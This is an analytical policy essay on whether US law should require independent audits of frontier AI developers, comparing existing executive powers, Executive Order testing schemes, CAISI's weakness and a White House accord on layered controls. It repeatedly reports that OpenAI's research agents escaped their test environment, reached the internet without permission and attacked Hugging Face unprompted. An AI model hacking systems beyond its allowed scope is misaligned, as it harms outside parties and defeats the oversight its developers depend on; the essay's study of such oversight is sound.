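In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a law include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, risk assessments, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to pace the frontier.

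### Why a company would ask for audits

OpenAI had asked for compulsory rules three days before Amodei's first essay. On 9 September Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", as quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI urged Congress to adopt testing standards, independent assessments, security requirements and incident reporting before adjourning in December. It also wanted mandatory evaluations of models before deployment, according to The Next Web.

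OpenAI's proposal did not name a bill and would put the duties on a small group of well-funded laboratories, not on start-ups or researchers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). OpenAI has since backed the FRONTIER Act, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that called for third-party audits of frontier models, and lobbied the governor to veto it, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*. By April 2026, the company was itself proposing "auditing regimes". Salvaggio allows that it may have objected more to state regulation, or to the details of the bill, than to the bill's aims. OpenAI says it supported some California bills it had not endorsed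 before because AI had suddenly become more capable.

Self-interest may also explain the companies' position. A company that already pays for safety work gains if its rivals must pay as well. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and an outside audit could reassure investors. A federal law might also spare them from differing state rules. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI asked Congress in June for a federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks and require government evaluations that could not block a release. By September, it was promising to support state legislation until Congress acted.

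Some also suspect that leading companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. According to InfoCom, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leaders stay ahead by letting them set the standards for everyone else. In a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, two researchers likewise listed "regulatory moats" among their worries about audits.

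Advocates usually answer concerns about cost by proposing to exempt smaller firms. Under the FRONTIER Act, as amuse on X describes it, only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would need continuing assessment by a licensed organisation. Large companies below those thresholds would face an annual audit.

Exemptions don't fully solve the problem. If only three organisations could do the work and each had a nine-month queue, a growing company that reached the threshold might have to wait, while an established rival already had an assessor. The bill would have a federal watchdog check the market for such barriers each year. Exemptions could also let a small company with an efficient but dangerous model avoid an audit altogether.

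None of this makes the arguments for audits wrong, since a company can want a good law for selfish reasons. But Gomez's complaint is a strong reason not to let the leading developers write the standards alone, which is roughly what the White House accord calls for.

### What to audit against

An accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules. AI has few equivalents. The Frontier Model Forum says that no technical standards exist for evaluating dangerous capabilities, so different assessors' results are hard to compare. The methods are also struggling to keep pace with the systems, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

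An auditor can check whether a company's statements are true without an industry standard. For example, an auditor can check whether a test environment can reach the internet, or whether the company investigated every alarm as it promised. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors begin with such claims and also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry.

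The lack of standards does more damage when an auditor has to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. If the auditor can only check the safeguard against the company's own policy, a vague policy is easier to satisfy than a strict one. If a law sets detailed requirements instead, companies may learn to meet little more than the wording. In his thezvi post, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He says that to comply with a California law, Anthropic wrote a framework separate from the safety policy it actually follows.

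Box-ticking is a risk with any standard, but auditors can use methods that are harder to prepare for. Security testers go beyond a checklist and look for an unexpected way in, combining small weaknesses until they find one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have similar freedom. This depends on auditors being good at the job, and a company that mainly wants a certificate will prefer a cheap and incurious one. For that reason, a working auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) for rules that would protect auditors who do the work properly from competitors who cut corners.

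### Which arguments call for a legal duty

The needs of buyers, insurers and investors justify voluntary audits. A customer can refuse to buy from an unaudited developer, and an insurer can charge that developer more. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves, so the market alone will probably produce too little auditing when the victims are people other than customers. Hugging Face, for example, was not harmed as a buyer of the OpenAI models that attacked it, so OpenAI's customers had little reason to demand an audit on its behalf.

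The limits of publication are a reason to let auditors see confidential material, whether or not a law requires it. The government's shortage of experts is relevant to who should do the checking, but not to whether companies may refuse it.

The developer's conflict of interest is a more direct reason to require audits. If audits are optional, the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse one or agree only to a narrow one. A refusal could warn customers, but only once audits are common enough that refusing looks unusual. Companies that take part also have costs that the others avoid, so a voluntary system can put careful developers at a disadvantage.

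The case for mandatory audits is strongest if companies are to restrain themselves together, because one major developer that stays out can undo the agreement by making the rest fear falling behind. Voluntary evaluators can get such an agreement started, as Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to do, but they can't stop a company from leaving. A US mandate would not bind Chinese developers, so it would solve only part of the problem.

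A compulsory audit may change nothing if the company can ignore the findings. Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The new Congress therefore faces the question of whether to require companies to fix what auditors find.

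## The case that a capable president and existing law are enough

The Trump administration responded to calls for compulsory audits by arguing that the government can already deal with a dangerous AI company, so it needs no new law. The argument is better than Trump's boastful version of it suggests, and much of it depends on what existing powers can do before anyone gets hurt.

### What Trump, Vance and the White House said

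On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. He blamed unnamed negative forces for stirring up fears of things that would never happen, according to the Chinese news report *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026).

Trump started posting about AI at 9:58 the next morning, according to *Trump goes OFF THE RAILS in social media posting spree* by Reese (2026), a hostile commentator. He wrote that AI needed no control or "guardrails" except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which the United States had "in spades". He added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" According to Scribner, he also said his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad "things", and described a "SICK conspiracy" against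 AI and data centres that pleased only China. In a later post, he attributed the outcry to America's lead over every other country, according to The National Memo's *'High IQ' Trump Says Nobody But He Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*.

Together, the posts give government a role. In an otherwise sceptical article, EURweb noted that Trump rejects substantially more regulation but relies on powers Washington already has and on a president willing to use them.

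Vice President JD Vance was worried about the companies' motives. In a clip that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted on 14 September, Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and called it "a bit of a trojan horse". 凤凰网, citing CBS, reports that he said in the same answer that the administration cared about the issue and wanted any rules to be smart and careful. He objected to letting the companies write the rules, as do some supporters of audits.

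In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an unnamed White House official said the companies had not agreed on what they wanted. "These people are not 12-year-olds", the official said, adding that if the companies found the situation so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, likewise said that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI without a regulatory framework.

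### Why a president might do better than a rule

A defender of the administration could point to how quickly it acted in June. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, would be subject to export controls. Anthropic switched both models off. The department had lifted the controls by 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. An agency that had to write a rule first would have needed to publish a proposal, collect comments and perhaps defend the result in court, which can take years. If Amodei is right that AI agents could take over the internet within a year, it would help to have someone in charge who can act within days.

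Rules also go out of date quickly in a field that changes this fast. An efficient but dangerous model could already fall below the fixed threshold in the House draft bill. A president who looks at each model as it arrives doesn't need a threshold. He can also weigh military and diplomatic consequences that an auditor would know nothing about, and he answers to voters, unlike an audit firm.

Vance's suspicion fits this argument, because companies that ask for regulation may hope to burden their rivals with it. But they may also simply want rules they can plan around. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the industry donated heavily to elect Trump on the promise that he would leave the technology alone. By late June, executives were telling Politico that his case-by-case interventions did more damage than anything President Biden had proposed.

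The official's remark about throttling is true but incomplete. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that in late September OpenAI delayed its newest model over safety concerns. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that such voluntary measures depend on the companies' goodwill, which he doesn't think is sufficient. Throttling also doesn't stop rivals from continuing, which is the problem Amodei's plan was meant to solve.

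### The race with China

Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down is that "whoever wins AI, wins". If an American company delays a model for a month to have it audited while a Chinese rival goes on sale, the United States loses some of its lead, and perhaps some of its influence over how safely other countries use the technology. Audits would also give Chinese spies more people to hack or recruit.

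The worry about delay is a stronger argument against pacing the industry than against audits. An auditor can check a developer's test networks and incident records without holding up a release, and Brundage doesn't want auditors to have a veto. Audits would still take up the time of engineers who could be building models, and a law that made companies fix every serious finding before release would sometimes delay a release. Audits also carry a real risk of spying, but a good audit might find the weak security that would let a spy copy a model outright.

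The administration has accepted delays of its own. Its June order kept Anthropic's best models from most customers for more than two weeks, and OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, CNA reports. The White House evidently thinks some dangers justify a pause. It disagrees with the reformers about who should decide, and whether to set the grounds for a pause in advance.

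China's government also did not seem especially pleased by the calls to slow down. On the day of Trump's posts, a foreign ministry spokesperson criticised the calls as "fear-mongering", according to Scribner. Beijing might say that regardless of what it privately hoped for, so the remark doesn't refute Trump. That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw an opening for safety talks with Beijing, so at least one of Trump's officials thought the race left room for some cooperation.

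### What existing powers can do before harm occurs

Trump says he has "tremendous" power over AI companies. The table lists the main federal tools for influencing these companies. Several are powerful, but Congress designed none of them to check whether an AI developer is running its systems safely.

| Power | What the government can do before harm occurs | What it can't readily do |
|---|---|---|
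| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Demand records and testimony; act against practices likely to injure consumers | Block a model without a settlement, a court order or a formal case |
| Computer-crime law | Deter break-ins and prosecute attempts | Inspect a company that nobody suspects of a crime |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get a model | Control how American staff use a model inside the company |
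| Procurement | Set safety terms for the models it buys | Bind a company that would rather lose the contract |
| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency | Deal with a danger that comes mainly from inside the country |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies report on their industry; put its own orders first | Set general safety standards for AI |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, it has used this authority against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data. Applying it to careless AI testing would be a small extension. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an investigation it had opened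 in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations and to make top executives testify. In one way this goes well beyond METR's visit to OpenAI, because a company that defies an FTC demand can end up in court, whereas METR had to accept the limits OpenAI set.

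But the subpoenas went out on 14 October, three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and they come from lawyers building a possible case about harm to consumers. Hugging Face was not a consumer whom OpenAI had misled, so the worst incident of the year does not fit neatly within the FTC's remit. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that an investigation can end in civil penalties. For a first offence, though, the agency can usually fine a company only if it breaks an order the agency has already won against it. On 1 October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

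Computer-crime law would be the natural law to apply to the July attack if a person had carried it out. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires prosecutors to prove that somebody meant to access a computer without permission. OpenAI told its agents to attack practice targets, but no published account suggests that anyone told them to attack Hugging Face, and a model can't stand trial. The government therefore has strong criminal powers against a person who uses AI to hack, but weak ones when a model hacks unprompted. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in security tests that lead to hacks, but the FTC handles civil cases.

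Export controls have had the most dramatic effect so far. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June order the first major use of export law against AI models, as opposed to chips. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that the order's legal basis is less solid than its effect suggests. Export law assumes that something crosses a border, but the weights of a model like Mythos stay on American servers, and foreigners only send it questions. Officials can try to treat foreign access as an export, even when the foreign user is in the United States, but it is debatable whether existing law supports this.

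The government got commitments from Anthropic in return for lifting the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with officials on protocols for future releases, and tell them about malicious activity. This agreement is useful, and it was faster than legislation. But it covers only one company, which made the deal while its best products were off the market, and it gives the public no way to check whether Anthropic keeps its side.

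The government is a large customer and can ask for audits of the AI it buys. In the best-known case of 2026, though, it pushed for fewer safeguards. On 3 March it designated Anthropic a national-security risk in the supply chain after the company refused to remove protections against using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Mediafax's *Donald Trump refuză reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*. Even if the military was entitled to insist, the government can use procurement to weaken safeguards as easily as to strengthen them.

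A president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act only against a threat that comes largely from abroad. The act might cover a foreign government's use of an American model, but probably not an American company's mistakes in its own test environment. The Defense Production Act is more promising because it lets officials collect information from industry, but Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence and has to renew most of it periodically.

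Congress can investigate too. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a letter about the Hugging Face attack. It asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley called the decision to keep testing "reckless" and asked for the reasoning behind it, along with a list of every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. METR and Redwood's report had not satisfied him, partly because the investigators could not query the model behind 95% of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

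Hawley's letter asked the questions an auditor would ask, but it was a request, and Congress would have to back it with a subpoena if OpenAI refused. When House members asked for incident logs by 24 August, OpenAI handed over only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

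Around the same time, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for judging the safety of OpenAI's models. OpenAI told both senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Van Hollen's request suggests that the agencies did not already have that access.

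### What Trump meant by having "stopped" Anthropic

Trump offered one piece of evidence that presidential control works. According to the text in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), he wrote that the administration had stopped people "like Dario (Anthropic!)", who was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He didn't say what Amodei had been doing or who stopped him, and the White House did not immediately answer when Axios asked. It is therefore unclear what he meant, but three episodes could fit.

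He may have meant the supply-chain designation in March. In that case the "bad thing" was Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models without certain limits, which hardly shows that the president protects the public from dangerous AI. Or he may have meant Mythos. *Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'* (Gokmen, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials asked Anthropic in the spring to pause wider access to that model for operators of critical digital infrastructure. He may also have meant the export order in June, which fits the word "stopped" best because Anthropic did switch its models off.

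If Trump was referring to the June order, he has an example of the executive branch acting quickly against a model that officials thought dangerous. The order is weaker evidence that the government would have known about the danger on its own.

### Punishing a company and knowing what it does

The main reply to Trump is that a government can't use its powers against something it doesn't know about. The June order began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that a researcher at the company had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help hackers, Reddie writes. Anthropic answered that the same technique worked on models that had been on sale for months. If that's right, either the government had missed a serious weakness for months or it shut down two products over a minor one. An independent check before release might have helped in either case.

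In May, OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet without permission, and its staff knew. No published account suggests that any federal official knew. The FTC could have subpoenaed OpenAI's records then, and export officials could have written a letter, but neither had a reason to.

Defenders of existing law argue that the threat of punishment gives companies a reason to find their own problems, and to hire auditors if that is the cheapest way to do it. This surely works to some extent, but less well when a company doubts that anyone will find out, or when the possible harm is more than the company could pay for. It can also backfire, because a firm that expects subpoenas may prefer not to write things down.

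A better answer is that the government can demand information without waiting for a disaster. The FTC can order companies to report on their business for a general study, as it did in 2024 for one on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. Curi reports that in October 2026, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them, after what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. If companies comply, officials will hear about cases like those of May and June much sooner.

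The mandate only partly closes the gap. It's unclear what law a company would break by ignoring the mandate. A company can also report only what it has noticed and recognised as an incident, and OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged what they saw on 27 June. An auditor could search the records for unreported cases. The FTC could in principle do this too, but it would need specialists and a reason to keep going back, and by then it would be doing something close to an audit.

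Defenders can fairly add that auditors also miss things, and that a yearly audit would probably not have caught the July attack in time. This is a good reason to doubt that audits are enough, but it does little to show that the government doesn't need them.

### When the president changes

The other main objection is that a safeguard that depends on one office-holder lasts only as long as that person wants it to. The Defense Production Act also provides the clearest example of this. In October 2023, Biden used the act to make developers of the largest models report their safety-test results to the government. Trump, who says existing powers are enough, cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That ended the use of those powers that most resembled a standing duty to inform the government.

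Policy can also shift within one presidency. In April, after a White House briefing, an "alarmed" Vance told the heads of the big AI companies on a call that "we all need to work together on this", according to Gokmen. By September Vance was warning about Trojan horses, and Trump was calling the alarm a hoax. Two weeks later Trump signed an accord that included outside audits, and his officials then took a tougher line in October. Some of these shifts may have been sensible responses to events, but a company deciding in spring how much to spend on safety would have had little idea what the government would expect by autumn.

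Discretion also makes it hard to tell a safety measure from a grudge. Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration since at least March, and Trump mocked its chief executive in the post where he claimed to have stopped him. The June order may have been entirely justified, but that would have been easier to believe if it had come from a rule that applied to every developer. Altman raised a related complaint about the limited launch of GPT-5.6. He said he had nothing against extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

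Defenders reply that voters can replace a president who handles AI badly. Voters do care about AI. In an AP-NORC poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast, and eight in ten said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control. But Trump can't run again, and voters choose a president for many reasons. They also can't judge how well he is controlling a company if neither he nor they know what goes on inside it.

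The defenders' stronger point is that laws also depend on the people who enforce them. A president who dislikes an audit law could appoint officials who don't enforce it, and Dean Ball's account of the government's own testing unit shows how quickly political leaders can hollow out an office. An energetic president might well do more with existing powers than an indifferent one would with a new statute. Still, a statute would require companies to hire auditors and keep records even while the responsible agency was idle, and the next administration could act on those records.

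Leading Democrats have proposed rules meant to outlast any one president. Barack Obama urged his party to draw up a framework covering AI safety, jobs and children's wellbeing, and later called for concrete laws. Former vice president Kamala Harris went further, proposing a slowdown, new legislation, a federal body to oversee AI, and an international agreement that would include China, according to EURweb. A president would presumably choose the head of that body, so the quality of the president would still matter. But Congress would set the head's duties, and a president could not cancel them by executive order.

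## What the executive branch does instead: voluntary testing and the White House accord

The Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies instead of a law. Developers can let federal agencies test a model before its release, and the six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to have outsiders check their safety controls. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department's testing unit (CAISSI), and a task force that Trump announced in October handle the government's part of this work.

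### How a model reaches federal testers

Federal testers have no standing right to a model, so the developer has to offer it. Developers can do this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). During the Biden administration, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. Testers can therefore look for dangers while the developer still has time to fix them and continue after release, but the developer decides what to do about the findings.

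Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, created another way for models that are unusually good at hacking. According to the text in the Federal Register, it has these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". It is free not to ask.
2. Agencies measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
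3. If the model passes, the developer can give the agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.
5. The developer releases the model. The order gives officials no power to stop it.

The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department unit set up to test frontier models. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security design the scheme, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department. CAISI therefore has no guaranteed part in the government's main scheme for testing frontier models.

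The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to tell customers, the public or Congress. Some secrecy makes sense, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and criminals might learn something too. But the secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is in the right place.

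The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with relevant expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. The nonprofit wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for funding. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

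The NSA may also have mixed motives. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the best frontier models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants to use a powerful hacking model might be less keen to see the model's release delayed, or might prefer that few others get it.

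### What 30 days can and can't cover

The order sets a maximum of 30 calendar days of access for the agencies, or about 21 working days. That is roughly what the voluntary standard among evaluators calls for, and about five times what SecureBio got with OpenAI's Astra. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer could give the agencies two days and still take part.

The 30-day window also depends on a release date. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Under the order, OpenAI could have asked the NSA to classify that model, but the 30-day window would never have opened. Federal testers are unlikely to see a model that a developer uses only for its own research, however capable it is.

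The order covers only hacking. The agreements with NIST cover major new models in general, but they bind only the companies that signed them.

The Congressional Research Service lists other ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: large developers might decline to take part, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. It also warns that hackers would have a reason to target federal systems that hold sensitive details of several companies' models. Companies that take part could face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. These questions would make the review more useful, but they also give companies a reason not to take part.

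The agencies had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and the voluntary framework, but the public could learn little about anything they had arranged with developers by then. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The lack of criteria matters commercially as well as for safety, because a bank or utility that gets a new model early can fix its software before attackers have the same tool, while its competitors wait.

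### How voluntary the scheme is

If federal testers find on the tenth day that a model can break into hospital networks, they can tell the developer and ask it to delay, or suggest that hospitals get the model first. If the developer refuses, the testers can do nothing more under the order. They would have to turn to another power, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

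Developers know this, which makes the scheme less voluntary than its text suggests. A company that ignores a request from the NSA may wonder what the Commerce Department will do next. OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 when the government asked. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, said that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order leaves room for this because it has no public rule that a company could cite if officials treated it worse than a rival.

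Officials had considered something stricter. Tom's Hardware reports that in the spring they briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and that an early unsigned draft would have made testing before release compulsory. Some in the administration publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines.

By late May the draft order was voluntary, with a 90-day window, and the White House had invited AI executives to the signing. It cancelled the ceremony after Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. A few days later he signed a nearly identical order, with changes that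 included shortening the window to 30 days.

The lobbying seems to have reduced the agencies' testing time more than their legal power, since the May draft already ruled out compulsory licensing. Losing sixty days is still serious, because testers with more time can go back and ask for better records, as METR did at OpenAI.

### CAISSI's money and leadership

CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an AP story published on 8 November. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits for its inquiry into OpenAI. Twenty-five such inquiries would use up CAISSI's entire budget, leaving nothing for salaries. CAISSI could probably get free credits from developers too, but it would then depend on the companies it tests, as METR did.

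Officials hired a director for the testing unit in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. Turnover hurts a testing unit more than most offices because someone senior has to negotiate access with each developer and, when testers find a problem, call the company's executives and insist on a fix. The acting director can do this but also has to run NIST.

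Agencies have to fund the June order's tasks from existing budgets, and the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearing house it is supposed to run, where companies and agencies would coordinate fixes for software flaws. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. A developer with strong models benefits if a competent federal tester's approval reassures customers, particularly if the tester can't block a release, but that interest doesn't make the request unreasonable.

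CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. AP compares this with car safety, where a government agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results, so a family can choose a safer car without trusting the manufacturer. If AI testers don't publish their results, a hospital can't choose a model this way, and researchers can't check whether the tests were any good.

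Secret testing can still help if the developer fixes what the testers find. But when CAISI published reports, outsiders could at least see that it was doing some work and compare its findings with the developer's own account. Without published reports, Congress has to rely on the agency's own account of the tests, and the public has little way to know whether testing continues.

### Two readings of the move towards the White House

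Officials recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who know about the discussions. They spoke to AP on condition of anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the unit.

Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress a finding that embarrasses a company the administration favours, or play up one about a company it dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, told AP she hopes such roles go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The informality makes the problem worse because a phone call may leave no record. When a formal order puts a unit under the White House, Congress knows whom to question about a change to a report.

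Others think, plausibly, that the move could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A small office deep inside the Commerce Department has little influence over companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a developer is more likely to respond to the office if it thinks the president's staff support the request. Testers who discover something alarming would also have a shorter route to someone who can act.

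The reporting line probably did not cause the silence, because Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August, and the request to staff was still recent in November. CAISI also had limited independence to lose, because no law protects it and officials had already shown they could remove its director at will.

Both readings could be right, since a unit can gain influence over companies while losing the freedom to contradict the president. The loss would matter more to outsiders, because a company or investor who reads that CAISSI found no serious problem wants to know that it would have reported one. If CAISSI resumed publishing its findings, including those awkward for companies close to the White House, that would be good evidence for the hopeful reading. A larger budget without published findings would be consistent with both readings.

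### The accord's four layers

Unlike federal testing, the White House accord of 29 September concerns how a company runs itself. Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg signed it themselves, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company.

The innermost layer is the company's own controls. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the companies also promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. These commitments cover much more than the June order does, because they include biology and don't depend on a release date. The hacking clause describes almost exactly what happened at Hugging Face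 in July.

OpenAI had controls of this kind before the attack, though, and its monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The accord's next layer is meant for cases where nobody acts on such an alarm. Each company will "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and problems are fixed. Such a team could have overruled the on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue if it had known about their decision and had the authority to stop the run, but the accord leaves both of those conditions to the company.

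An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. The words "or evaluator" let a company use a nonprofit such as METR instead of a professional audit firm. An ordinary model test still shouldn't count as an audit, because measuring how well a model can hack does not show whether the company's monitoring and detection work. However, nobody outside the company decides whether a particular assessment was enough.

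Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure the company fixes what they find. This could help when a warning doesn't reach the people in charge, as happened at OpenAI in the summer. But boards usually meet only a few times a year, so the committee would need to hear about serious findings between meetings.

A committee's independence also depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power at Meta, so he can outvote directors who delay his project by insisting on an expensive fix. They could still resign publicly, which few chief executives would want during a safety dispute.

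### What the accord leaves open

The accord describes who should check and whom they report to, but gives few details about the check itself. The table lists the main gaps.

| Matter | What the accord provides | What each company can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Controls should operate "as intended"; companies will meet regularly to agree on standards | What it intends, until they agree |
| Choice of auditor | The auditor or evaluator must be independent | Whom to hire, and what counts as independent |
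| Access | Nothing specific | Which records, staff and models the auditor sees |
| Publication | The board committee receives the reports | Whether anyone else may read them |
| Deadlines | Companies should resolve problems "promptly" | When audits start, how often they happen, and how long a fix may take |
| Sanctions | None | What happens after a bad report |

Together, these gaps allow very different audits to satisfy the same promise. One company could hire a firm that already advises it, show that firm the records of one well-run team, and give the favourable report to its board. Another could let a demanding auditor search its incident files for three months. A customer could not tell the two companies apart, because neither has to publish anything.

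The signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. If companies don't publish the audit results, that confidence would have to come from knowing only that an audit took place. As with CAISI, some details should stay secret, but a company could publish the auditor's name, the audit's scope and the overall conclusion without helping a hacker.

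A company that publicly promised outside audits and then quietly skipped them might still face sanctions, because the FTC could act if the company had deceived its customers. But the FTC would have to show that the company had broken its promise, which is hard to do when the promise is vague. For example, a company that had not yet hired an auditor could say that it was still looking for a good one.

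According to AP, the administration had not said by early November how it would monitor whether the companies keep their promises. This makes the accord weaker than a voluntary scheme has to be. The government could ask each company every six months who its auditor was and publish the answers, which would require no new law and few experts.

### The defence of the accord and an auditor's criticism

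Zuckerberg defended the accord the day after he signed it. In a post reproduced by The Western Journal, he called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of review. He thought this should make people more confident that the technology will work as intended. He had made a similar point at the White House about reassuring the public and Meta's customers, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

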